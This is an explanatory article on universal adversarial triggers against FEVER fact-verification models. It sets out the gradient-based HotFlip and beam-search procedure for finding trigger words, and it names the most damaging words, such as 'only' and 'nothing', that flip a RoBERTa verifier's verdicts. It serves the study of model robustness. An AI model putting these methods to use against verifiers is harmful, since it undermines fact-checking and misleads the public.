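# Universal adversarial triggers against fact verification models

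## Fact verification models and what a universal trigger is

A fact verification model, or verifier, uses machine learning to predict whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Researchers build verifiers because checking a single claim by hand can take a professional fact-checker several hours or even days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*). A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed word or short phrase that changes a verifier's predictions on many different inputs when added to the claim or the evidence.

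### The task and its three verdicts

The best-known dataset for the task is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) introduced it with 185,445 claims that annotators had checked against the opening sections of Wikipedia articles.

One claim from their annotation guidelines is "Schindler's List received no awards." Wikipedia records that the film won seven Academy Awards, so the correct verdict is REFUTES. Had the claim been that the film received an award, the same evidence would make the correct verdict SUPPORTS. And a verifier that gets the original claim together with a sentence about the film's director, and nothing else, ought to return NOT ENOUGH INFO, or NEI. (Some papers write SUPPORTED and REFUTED for the same labels.)

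NEI covers more cases than many people would expect. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose it for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence is a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because that sentence does not rule out her holding both citizenships.

The claims are artificial. Annotators took a sentence from Wikipedia, wrote a claim containing a single fact, and then altered it in up to six ways: they rephrased it, negated it, swapped in a similar or a dissimilar thing, or made it more specific or more general. During trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without simply adding "not", so the designers changed the interface to discourage this. The habit matters for triggers because some phrases, called giveaway phrases, go along with one label in the training data whatever the evidence, and a model can learn to predict the label from the phrase alone.

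Annotators labelled the claims in a separate round. The labels look fairly reliable, since Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 examples and found only four with the wrong label. An error in the original label therefore rarely explains why an added word flips a verdict. The training set is unbalanced, with 80,035 SUPPORTS claims, 29,775 REFUTES and 35,639 NEI. The development and test sets each hold 3,333 claims per class, so random guessing scores about 33 percent on them.

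### Where the verdict sits in the pipeline

Verdict prediction is one step in the pipeline that Guo and colleagues describe. The pipeline starts with claim detection, which selects statements worth checking, such as a figure for how many Americans had COVID-19 in January, and leaves out statements like "water is wet". Evidence retrieval then finds relevant text, verdict prediction compares the claim with that text, and justification production explains the result to a reader.

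Most systems treat their evidence as factual. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states this assumption explicitly and says that evidence documents must therefore come from trustworthy sources. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". A verdict describes how a claim relates to the evidence, so a false claim can be correctly labelled "supported" if the evidence is wrong.

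Much of the difficulty is in retrieving evidence. Thorne and colleagues built a baseline system whose verdict component reached 80.82 percent accuracy on the development set when given the evidence annotators had marked. When the system had to find its own evidence, accuracy fell to 52.09 percent, even without a penalty for citing the wrong sentences.

The central experiments on triggers, in Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein's *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (2020), avoid this difficulty by testing only the verdict step. According to copenlu's *Dataset Card for fever_gold_evidence*, which documents their data, SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims come with the annotators' own evidence. NEI claims have no such evidence, so the researchers used an earlier FEVER system to retrieve sentences for them. This is a sensible way to measure how a word affects a verdict, because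 a retrieval failure can't be mistaken for a successful attack. But it provides little information about a full system, where a word added to the claim also enters the search query and may change which evidence is retrieved.

### How a classifier reads a claim and its evidence

A typical verifier starts from a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, which researchers at Facebook AI trained to fill in hidden words in a large body of ordinary text and released in 2019. Researchers turn the model into a verifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on claims and evidence with known verdicts.

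The model receives both texts as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with a marker between the two texts. If several evidence sentences bear on the claim, the simple approach that Guo and colleagues describe is to join them into a single string first. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates with information from all the other tokens in both texts. A final layer converts the vector at the start of the sequence into three scores. The softmax function rescales these into probabilities that add up to one, and the verdict is the label with the highest probability.

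The model's verdict need not depend on the evidence, because training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model reaches them. If a word in the claim predicts the label well enough, that word alone can determine the verdict. FEVER claims are also short, averaging 9.4 tokens, so a single added word makes up roughly a tenth of the new claim.

The same kind of model handles natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (usually called neutral). If the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, SUPPORTS corresponds to entailment, REFUTES to contradiction and NEI to neutral. Much of what researchers know about triggers comes from NLI, and how well it applies to fact verification depends on how similar the two tasks are.

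*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) names the need to find evidence in a large body of text as a key difference between fact verification and natural language inference (NLI), though this difference disappears when an experiment supplies the evidence. Evidence can also be more complicated than an NLI premise, which is typically one sentence. Thorne and colleagues report that 16.82 percent of FEVER claims require combining several sentences.

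They also directly tested how interchangeable the tasks are by giving FEVER claims, with the correct evidence, to a model trained on SNLI, the Stanford NLI dataset. It scored 38.54 percent, barely above guessing, while the same architecture trained on FEVER scored at least 80.82 percent. A model can therefore learn one task and be close to useless at the other, even though the two share a form. So an NLI result about triggers is a reason to run the experiment on FEVER, but it can't replace that experiment.

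### What makes a trigger universal

An ordinary adversarial attack works on one input at a time. An attacker takes the claim about Schindler's List, tries different wordings until the verdict flips, and starts again for the next claim. In a universal trigger attack, the attacker looks for one sequence of tokens that works across a group of inputs. These inputs usually share a correct label, called the source class, and the attacker wants the model to predict a different label, called the target class.

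Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, write the attacker's goal as

$$\underset{t}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\right]$$

Here *x* is an input from the group under attack, *t* is the trigger, *f(t; x)* is the model's prediction when the trigger is placed before the input, and *ỹ* is the target class. The loss ℒ is small when the model gives the target class a high probability. The expectation 𝔼 means that the attacker minimises the average loss over the group, so a trigger can fail on some inputs and still achieve a low average loss. For a single-input attack, the average has only one term.

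Some attacks apply the same rules to many claims but are not universal in this sense. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, wrote 65 rules that rewrite common FEVER sentence patterns. One turns "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt." These rewrites lowered the accuracy of several FEVER systems by 11 to 29 percentage points. But each rule applies only to claims that match its pattern, whereas a trigger can be put in front of any claim.

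The difference matters most for the access an attacker needs. White-box access means having the model's parameters and its gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change to the input would change the loss, whereas black-box access means having neither. Wallace and colleagues used gradients to choose promising replacement words, so their search requires white-box access to some model. Using the finished trigger requires no such access, because someone who has never seen the verifier can copy the word from a web page and add it to a claim. The attacker may not need the target's parameters for the search either, since they can train their own model on similar data and hope the trigger also works on the target.

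That hope matters in practice because outsiders rarely have the parameters of a system that a company runs. Most attacks that alter claims assume black-box access, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025).

Wallace and colleagues introduced universal triggers in 2019 with experiments on sentiment analysis, NLI, reading comprehension and text generation. On SNLI, putting "nobody" before the hypothesis led one model to label 99.43 percent of entailment examples as contradictions. They also saw triggers as a way to analyze models, because a word that works on thousands of unrelated inputs can't depend on the details of any one of them and so reveals something general about how the model maps inputs to labels. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein applied the method to FEVER in 2020.

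### Three questions for any reported success

A strong trigger changes the model's prediction, leaves the correct verdict the same, and has the same effect on other models. A trigger that meets only one or two of these conditions may still be interesting, but it is a weaker result than it appears from the headline number.

Researchers measure changed predictions in several ways, which can give quite different numbers for the same attack. Suppose a verifier correctly labels all 30 claims in a set, ten from each class. An attacker then adds a trigger to the ten SUPPORTS claims. The verifier now labels eight of them REFUTES and two SUPPORTS, and its other twenty verdicts don't change.

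Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 22 out of 30, or 73 percent. (FEVER's official score also requires the right evidence sentences, which makes no sense when the experimenter supplies them.) Macro F1 takes more work. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 averages F1 over the classes with equal weight:

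| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.33 |
| REFUTES | 10/18 = 0.56 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 0.71 |
| NEI | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Macro F1 | | | 0.68 |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Wallace and colleagues used the term for reading comprehension, where they counted a success only if the model's answer matched the target answer exactly. In fact verification, it is the share of attacked claims that get the target label, here eight out of ten, or 80 percent. The same attack yields an accuracy of 73 percent, a macro F1 of 0.68 and an accuracy of 20 percent on the ten attacked claims alone, so these figures are hard to interpret without knowing which claims each one covers.

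A large drop in accuracy also needs to be compared with the drop that other words cause. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later and separate work, used the Wallace method as one of its baselines on SNLI. In one comparison, the word the method found, "mars", cut accuracy from 91.0 percent to 0.1 percent, while "sisters", from a baseline of random triggers, cut it to 0.6 percent. This is an NLI result and may not carry over to FEVER, but it is a good reason to ask how much of the effect comes from the search and how much from inserting almost any odd word.

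A changed prediction is an error only if the old verdict is still correct. For example, adding "no" to the start of the supported claim "Awards went to Schindler's List" produces "No awards went to Schindler's List", so a verifier that switches to REFUTES is right. Every metric above would still count this switch as a success for the attacker if it used the old label as the correct answer. If the trigger had reversed the meaning of four of the eight flipped claims in the example in this way, the real success rate would be 40 percent.

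Label preservation is the condition that the correct verdict stays the same after the insertion. It is easy to neglect because checking it usually takes human readers. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, argue that a rewritten FEVER claim often counts as a successful attack under standard metrics even when the rewriting has corrupted its meaning. Liu and colleagues want an effective attack to preserve both the label and the fluency of the claim, since otherwise a failure may only show that the model is sensitive to noise. They add that the field still has no standard set of models, metrics and limits on how much an attacker may change, so comparing success rates across papers is risky.

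A trigger transfers if it also works on a model or dataset that was not used to find it. A trigger that does not transfer may exploit a quirk of one model's parameters, and it is of little use to an attacker without white-box access to the target.

Thorne and Vlachos proposed a score for FEVER attacks that touches on all three questions. The score is the systems' average error rate on the valid adversarial claims, multiplied by the share of submitted claims that were valid, meaning grammatical and correctly labelled. An attack that causes an average error rate of 60 percent but makes half of its claims invalid scores 30 percent. An average of 60 percent could come from a moderate effect on every system or from very high error rates on a few and low rates on the rest, so to judge transfer one would want to see each system's error rate separately.

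## How a trigger word is found

To find a trigger, an attacker estimates how much each word in the model's vocabulary would lower the average loss for the target class, and then tests the most promising words on real claims. For a one-word trigger and a fixed set of source-class claims, the universal objective that Wallace and colleagues set out becomes

$$w^{*}=\underset{w\in\mathcal{V}}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p(\tilde{y}\mid w,c_i,d_i)$$

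Here 𝒱 is the vocabulary, *w* is a candidate word, *N* is the number of claims, *cᵢ* is the *i*-th claim, *dᵢ* is its evidence, and *ỹ* is the target class. The model assigns the target class probability *p* when *w* precedes the claim. The negative logarithm of *p* is the cross-entropy loss, which Wallace and colleagues used for their attacks on classifiers. This loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 6.9 when *p* is 0.001. FEVER has three verdicts, so there are six pairs of source and target class, and each pair needs its own search.

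The attacker wants to flip verdicts, but a low average loss doesn't guarantee that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker tests two words on ten supported claims. The first word raises the probability of REFUTES to 0.9 on eight claims and leaves it at 0.001 on the other two, so it flips eight verdicts with an average loss of 1.47. The second raises it to 0.4 on all ten, while SUPPORTS stays at 0.5, so it flips none. Yet its average loss is only 0.92, so an attacker minimizing the loss would choose the second word. Attackers use the loss anyway because it falls as the probability of REFUTES climbs from 0.1 to 0.3, which helps guide the search, while the number of flipped verdicts stays the same.

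Trying every word on every claim would find the best trigger word, but it would take a lot of computation. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, searched on a FEVER validation set with 6,207 SUPPORTS examples. (The original data has only 3,333 claims per class, but a claim appears once for each annotated piece of evidence.) Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, report a vocabulary of about 30,000 words for the text classifiers they attack. With that vocabulary, an exhaustive search over the SUPPORTS examples would take about 186 million runs of the model for a single target class. An exhaustive search for three-word triggers would be infeasible, since there are 27 trillion of them.

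### Why gradient descent does not work directly

Gradient descent is the usual way to minimise a loss. It makes many small changes, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, but a word can't be changed by a small amount.

The gradient can be computed by replacing a table lookup with a multiplication. A model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, by looking up a row in a large table, and a lookup has no derivative. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else, gives the same row. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain that this multiplication is differentiable in *ADAPT*, a method for finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model.

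The attacker can't simply follow the gradient, because a small step from "the" might produce a vector that is 97 percent "the" and 3 percent "nobody", which isn't a word that can be typed into a claim.

One way around this is to take the step and then round to the nearest real word. Wallace and colleagues tried this method, called projected gradient descent, and found that it converged more slowly than the linear approximation they adopted instead. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also compares the two methods. On positive movie reviews, a three-word trigger found by rounding cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 91.0 to 68.0 percent, while one found by linear approximation cut it to 8.6 percent. For one-word triggers on SNLI, the methods did about equally well. Rounding found "nobody", which left 0.06 percent accuracy on entailment examples, and linear approximation found "mars",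 which left 0.12 percent.

### The HotFlip step

The linear approximation comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). They attacked a classifier that reads news articles character by character. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from "World" with 57 percent confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95 percent. They needed to find the most damaging change without running the classifier on every possible one.

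The derivation starts from a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current point. Let *e* be the embedding of the current trigger word and *e′* the embedding of a candidate. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(e')\approx\mathcal{L}(e)+(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

The gradient ∇ₑℒ is a list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of the embedding increases. Since ℒ(*e*) is the same for every candidate, only the last term matters for the ranking, which gives the rule

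$$\underset{e'\in\mathcal{V}}{\arg\min}\ (e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

where 𝒱 now stands for the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary. Each word's score is a dot product: subtract the current embedding from the candidate's, multiply the result by the gradient coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. A negative score predicts that the swap will lower the loss.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same quantity in terms of one-hot vectors. They represented a flip from character *a* to character *b* as a vector with −1 at *a* and +1 at *b*, so the estimated change in loss is the derivative for *b* minus the derivative for *a*. By the chain rule, the one-hot derivative for any token is the dot product of its embedding and the gradient ∇ₑℒ, so both versions give the same estimate. Their attack, HotFlip, raises the loss for the correct label, whereas a targeted trigger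 search lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for an input. Scoring each word in the vocabulary then takes only a dot product. Wallace and colleagues report that, for all the models they considered, scoring the entire vocabulary this way took less computation than a single forward pass.

To find a trigger word that works across many claims, an attacker can compute a gradient for each claim in a batch, average them and score the vocabulary once using the mean. This works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. Directions that help on one claim and hurt on another tend to cancel, leaving those that help across the batch.

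In this invented example, each embedding has only two numbers. The current word has the embedding (0.2, 0.1) and the averaged gradient is (−1.0, 0.5). Candidate A has the embedding (0.9, −0.3) and candidate B has (0.3, 0.4).

| Candidate | Candidate minus current | Dot product with the gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, −0.4) | (0.7 × −1.0) + (−0.4 × 0.5) | −0.90 |
| B | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.1 × −1.0) + (0.3 × 0.5) | +0.05 |

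The rule picks A. If the current average loss is 2.0, the approximation predicts a loss of 1.1 for A and 2.05 for B.

### Why the true loss still needs checking

A straight-line approximation is reliable only for small moves, and swapping one word for another is a jump. In the example, A lies 0.81 from the current word and B only 0.32, so the estimate for A is less reliable. Suppose the real loss curves upwards, adding twice the squared distance to each estimate. The true loss is then 1.1 + 1.3 = 2.4 for A and 2.05 + 0.2 = 2.25 for B. Both are worse than keeping the current word, and A is the worst. The formula also favours distant words, because doubling the distance in a promising direction doubles the predicted gain.

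The attacker therefore uses the scores only to shortlist the best *k* candidates, then puts each one in front of the claims, runs the model and keeps the word with the lowest measured loss. When Wallace and colleagues used five trigger words to attack a sentiment classifier, they found that testing more candidates greatly improved the results.

Later methods also score candidates with a gradient-based estimate before testing them on the model. Xu and colleagues rank every possible one-word substitution in a text by the first-order estimate, then test the substitutions on the classifier in that order and stop after a set number of failures in a row. They compute the estimate with a mask token in place of the original word, as a neutral starting point. Cardoso and colleagues' ADAPT draws its gradient-based swaps from the 512 tokens with the best scores and measures 32 candidates at each iteration.

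Measuring the true loss may contribute more to finding a trigger than the gradient does. The random baseline in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, which found "sisters", samples words from the vocabulary and selects among them by measured loss, without using a gradient. For four of SNLI's six pairs of source and target class, the baseline's word left the model's accuracy within one percentage point of the level that the gradient search reached. The gradient search did better on the other two, by 9 points when turning neutral into entailment and by 7 when turning contradiction into neutral.

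A likely explanation is that many words work as triggers. Wallace and colleagues ran their search from several random starting points, reached similar losses each time, and concluded that several effective triggers exist. Xu and colleagues found that 95 percent of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5 percent of texts when substituted at some position. These results come from NLI and ordinary text classification. If only a handful of words worked against a verifier, random sampling would be much less likely to find one, so the gradient could matter more.

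### From one step to a full search

The complete procedure repeats the HotFlip step. Wallace and colleagues first chose a trigger length, since longer triggers are more effective but easier to notice. On positive movie reviews, a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 86.2 percent to 46 percent with one trigger word, 29.1 percent with three and 13 percent with ten. They began with a trigger made of repeated copies of "the" and put it in front of a batch of inputs from the source class. They computed the average gradient over the batch, used it to replace the trigger words, and repeated this with new batches until the trigger stopped changing. They searched on development data and measured the effect on separate test data (SQuAD, whose test set is hidden, needed a different split), so the reported drops don't come from fitting the trigger to the examples used to measure it.

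The starting word made little difference. Wallace and colleagues got similar results when they started instead from the token closest to the mean of all the embeddings.

When a trigger has several words, the best second word depends on the first, so the attacker uses beam search, which keeps several partial sequences at each step. Suppose the beam size is 5 and the shortlist has 20 words. At each position, from left to right, the attacker extends each of the five current sequences with its 20 best-scoring candidates, measures the loss of all 100 results on the current batch and keeps the best five. With a beam size of 1, the attacker keeps only the best sequence at each position.

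Wallace and colleagues used these settings:

| Task | Starting trigger | Shortlist per position | Beam size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | "the the the" | 20 | 1 |
| NLI (SNLI) | "the" | 40 | 1 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | "the", repeated | 20 | 5 |
| Text generation (GPT-2) | "a", six times | 100 | 1 |

Beam search brought little or no improvement in classification, but it helped substantially in reading comprehension, where the trigger has to surround a fixed false answer with words that make a model select it. The classification result makes sense for one-word triggers, which have no other word to coordinate with. Ebrahimi and colleagues found beam search much better than greedy search on a classification task, but they made several character changes to the same article, and those changes had to work together.

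The last refinement is to average gradients over several models as well as over inputs. For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues searched with two models of different architecture and kept a third out of the search to test transfer. Both models in the search used pretrained GloVe word vectors. Models used together need a shared embedding space because each gradient refers to one space, and an average of gradients from unrelated spaces would be meaningless.

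Averaging over several models can weaken a trigger against its original target. In reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues compared a search on one model with a search on two copies trained from different random seeds. Using two copies lowered the success rate against the first model from 48.3 to 34.4 percent for "who" questions and by less for "when" and "where" questions, and made no difference for "why" questions. An attacker might accept that loss in the hope that the trigger will transfer better to other models.

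### The search on FEVER

Atanasova and colleagues applied the same formula to a RoBERTa verifier with 125 million parameters. They started from the word "a", used batches of four examples and averaged the gradient over all batches. The search ran for three epochs, or passes through the data, and after each one they replaced the starting word with the best-performing word so far.

The search took 28.75 minutes on average, on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Training the verifier took 155 minutes, so an attacker who has already trained a model can find triggers in less than a fifth of that time. A variant with an added objective for preserving the claim's meaning took nearly six times as long as the plain search.

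Atanasova and colleagues averaged their results over the ten best triggers for each pair of source and target class. They explain that lower-ranked words don't reduce the verifier's performance substantially, so including them would only smooth the results. This is a reasonable choice, but the averages depend partly on how many triggers are included, and an attacker would use only the best one.

The researchers used only single-word triggers because they planned to generate new claims containing them. Putting "nothing" in front of an existing claim produces an odd sentence, so they also trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to write claims that contain a trigger word naturally. In training, GPT-2 received five words followed by the evidence and the claim. One word came from the claim and the other four were random, which taught the model to use whichever word fitted.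 In the attack, the researchers gave GPT-2 five triggers and a piece of evidence, and it wrote the claim. They then discarded any claim that contained no trigger, or to which a separate NLI model did not assign the intended label.

A single word fits easily into this scheme, since many English sentences about Cyprus contain "major". It is harder to fit in a sequence like "zoning tapping fiennes", the three-word sentiment trigger that Wallace and colleagues found. Atanasova and colleagues say that longer triggers would have required additional objectives to produce well-formed claims.

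A single trigger may be only part of a word, such as "didn", which was found on FEVER. Using word pieces can cause a problem after a swap, because the model may split the new text into different tokens from those used in the search. When Wallace and colleagues attacked GPT-2, which also uses word pieces, they turned the trigger back into text and split it again after each replacement. With triggers of three to six pieces, the problem rarely affected the search.

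### Searches for triggers that read naturally

The basic objective includes no requirements for grammar or meaning. Such requirements can greatly limit an attack. In HotFlip's word-level experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap in a movie review only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they ruled out changes to very common words. With at most two swaps, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2 percent of those it had classified correctly. A trigger search has none of these limits, and its results often look strange. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) counted how often the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur in the movie-review data. The words in this trigger average 14 occurrences, against 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews, so a simple frequency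 filter could catch them.

Song and colleagues responded by changing where the search takes place. They used a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers, called noise, into a phrase, and they searched over the noise. Because the noise is continuous, gradient steps work on it directly:

$$n_{s+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\left[n_s+\eta\,\nabla_{n_s}\mathcal{L}(F(t;x),y)\right]$$

Here *nₛ* is the noise after *s* steps, *t* is the phrase that the generator makes from it, *F* is the classifier, *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label and η is the step size. The sign is plus because this attack raises the loss for the correct label and has no target class. After each step, the operation Π moves the noise back into a ball 𝓑 around its starting point if it has left, since noise far from the noise used to train the generator tends to produce bad text. Choosing a word is still not differentiable,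 so the method uses a differentiable approximation for that stage.

Song and colleagues ran this search from 256 starting points, with 1,000 steps each. They ranked the resulting phrases by the classifier's accuracy plus 0.05 times GPT-2's average loss per token on the phrase, which is low for predictable text. Both the generator and the final ranking therefore favor natural phrases.

On SNLI, Song and colleagues' phrase "the man drowned in hospital and died in" cut accuracy on neutral examples from 86.5 to 3.3 percent, while an eight-word trigger from the Wallace method cut it to zero. Human raters judged 44 percent of Song and colleagues' attack texts natural, compared with 23 percent for the Wallace method and 83 percent for real text. The phrases can also change what a text means. A hypothesis that opens with a man drowning describes a different scene, so its original label may no longer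 apply. Eight added words would also nearly double the length of a typical FEVER claim.

Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, kept the search over words and added a second term to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathcal{L}_{adv}(t)-\frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}p(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

The first term is low when the trigger makes a language model fail to fill in a hidden word correctly. The sum adds the probabilities that the language model gives each trigger token after the tokens before it. Dividing by *n* − 1 gives the average for a trigger of *n* tokens, and α sets how much this average counts. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it, so the term is undefined for a one-word trigger and could not have helped on FEVER. The term also does not tie the trigger to the input, and Xu and Wang consider such a tie unrealistic for a trigger that has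 to work on every input.

Xu and Wang ran the search on a general RoBERTa model and then attacked versions fine-tuned for six classification tasks. Two of the tasks concern fake news and fake reviews, but the models classify a text without any evidence, so this isn't fact verification. On every dataset, at least one value of α gave a higher success rate than leaving the extra term out. This is surprising because the term pulls the search away from its main goal, though choosing the best of several values afterwards may explain part of the result. When asked to choose the more natural of two texts, ChatGPT picked the five-token LinkPrompt version over the version without the term in 74 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The triggers include "Loading Results View" and "Related Articles Sega Console Controller", which resemble web page menus more than anything a person would write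 in a claim. Xu and Wang acknowledge that humans still find their triggers unnatural.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* adds two restrictions to the Wallace method for three-word sentiment triggers. It allows only words that fit common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun, and it subtracts 0.00005 times the trigger's GPT-2 perplexity from the score that the search maximises. The multiplier is small because perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, reaches values up to 100,000 here. The search tests 100 candidates per position with a beam size of 5.

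The restricted triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews to 4 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the unrestricted Wallace method. They did slightly worse at flipping negative reviews to positive, where accuracy fell to 12.1 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for the Wallace method. The gain on positive reviews must come from elsewhere in the search or from chance, because a restriction can only remove options.

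Putting the trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a favourable review may well change the correct label as well as the model's prediction. Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues had excluded sentiment words from their own searches for this reason. On FEVER, the corresponding words are negations such as "nothing". Atanasova and colleagues tried to steer the search away from them with the added meaning objective instead of a list of banned words.

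## White-box experiments on FEVER: what one added word does to verdicts

Adding one word to the front of a claim can make a verifier miss nearly every supported claim in FEVER, but it has much less effect on refuted claims. Atanasova and colleagues searched for trigger words in all six directions, from each correct verdict to each wrong one. Their ten best words for turning SUPPORTS into REFUTES cut the verifier's F1 on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.060 on average. The ten best words for turning REFUTES into SUPPORTS only cut its F1 on refuted claims from 0.846 to 0.749.

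### The verifier and the data

Atanasova and colleagues fine-tuned their RoBERTa verifier on FEVER for four epochs and kept the version from the best epoch. The attack added one word to the front of the claim and left the evidence unchanged. SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims came with evidence chosen by annotators, and NEI claims came with retrieved sentences. A supported claim like "Schindler's List received an award" would become "nothing Schindler's List received an award".

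Before the attack, the verifier had a macro F1 of 0.866, which is normal for this kind of model. Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), reports 0.887 for another RoBERTa verifier that also received the annotators' evidence. The attack's success was therefore not due to an unusually weak verifier.

The researchers searched for triggers on the validation set but don't state which split they used to measure the damage. They may have used the same data, since the starting F1 of 0.866 is close to the 0.862 that their training runs averaged on the validation set. Reusing the claims would make the results look slightly too good. But one word can overfit only slightly to thousands of supported examples, so this can't explain a drop from 0.938 to 0.060, though it could matter for the smallest effects.

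### Results in the six directions

The table gives Atanasova and colleagues' results. Each "after" figure is an average over the ten best words for that direction, and the last column shows how much the result varies across those words.

| Correct verdict → attacker's target | F1 before | F1 after | Drop | Spread over the ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS → REFUTES | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.878 | ±0.034 |
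| SUPPORTS → NEI | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.327 | ±0.360 |
| REFUTES → SUPPORTS | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.097 | ±0.027 |
| REFUTES → NEI | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.131 | ±0.026 |
| NEI → REFUTES | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.132 | ±0.030 |
| NEI → SUPPORTS | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.024 | ±0.054 |
| Overall | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.264 | ±0.289 |

The overall figure of 0.602 is the unweighted average of the six rows above it, and it's a poor summary because the drop is uneven. SUPPORTS → REFUTES alone accounts for 55 percent of the total drop, and the two SUPPORTS rows together account for 76 percent.

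F1 is also not a share of claims, which makes the drops easy to misjudge. For a single class it can be written as

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{TP+FP+P}$$

where *TP* is the number of claims in the class that the verifier labels correctly, *FP* is the number of other claims that it wrongly puts in the class, and *P* is the size of the class. If *FP* is zero, an F1 of 0.938 means that the verifier recognises 88 percent of supported claims, and an F1 of 0.060 means that it recognises 3 percent. The average trigger then costs it about 85 of every 100 supported claims. For REFUTES → SUPPORTS, the same calculation gives a fall from 73 to 60 percent, or about 13 of every 100 refuted claims. A realistic number of false positives would shift these estimates by a few points.

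The difference between the two directions is far too large to come from their different starting levels. SUPPORTS does seem to be a hard target, since NEI claims lost 0.132 of F1 when the attacker aimed for REFUTES and only 0.024 when it aimed for SUPPORTS. But refuted claims were also hard to move towards NEI, so the choice of target is only part of the attacker's problem. The likely cause is that FEVER has strong giveaway phrases for REFUTES, especially negations, and no equally strong ones for SUPPORTS.

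This asymmetry affects who could use such an attack. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger of adversarial attacks as letting false claims evade detection. An attacker with that aim has to start from refuted claims, where one-word triggers are weak. The triggers work much better for making a true claim look false, but the attacker would then need control over the claim's wording, for instance by reposting it with an extra word.

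### The strongest words

The most damaging word on supported claims was "only", which left an F1 of 0.014, followed by "nothing" at 0.017. Atanasova and colleagues found both in the search for SUPPORTS → REFUTES. The most damaging word for SUPPORTS → NEI was "neither", at 0.047. For REFUTES → SUPPORTS it was "some", which left an F1 of 0.687. Again assuming no false positives, "some" reduces the share of refuted claims that the verifier recognises from 73 to 52 percent.

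Eight of the 18 top words (three for each direction) are negations, such as "nobody" and "nowhere", so some of the resulting "errors" may be correct verdicts.

Scores can vary a lot between words within the same direction. The spreads in the table appear to be standard deviations, since combining the six rows on that assumption gives an overall spread of 0.29, almost exactly the reported figure. For SUPPORTS → REFUTES, a mean of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 0.034 imply that none of the ten words scored above about 0.16, so all ten nearly eliminated the SUPPORTS verdict.

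The SUPPORTS → NEI results are very different, with a mean of 0.611 and a standard deviation of 0.360. If "neither" had been the only strong word and the other nine had equal scores, the standard deviation would have been 0.19. Three words near 0.05 and seven near 0.85 would produce a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.37, close to the reported values. The list therefore probably contains about three strong words and about seven that do little, and the mean describes neither group. The strong words matter most to an attacker, but the weak ones are better evidence of whether verifiers are generally easy to push from SUPPORTS to NEI.

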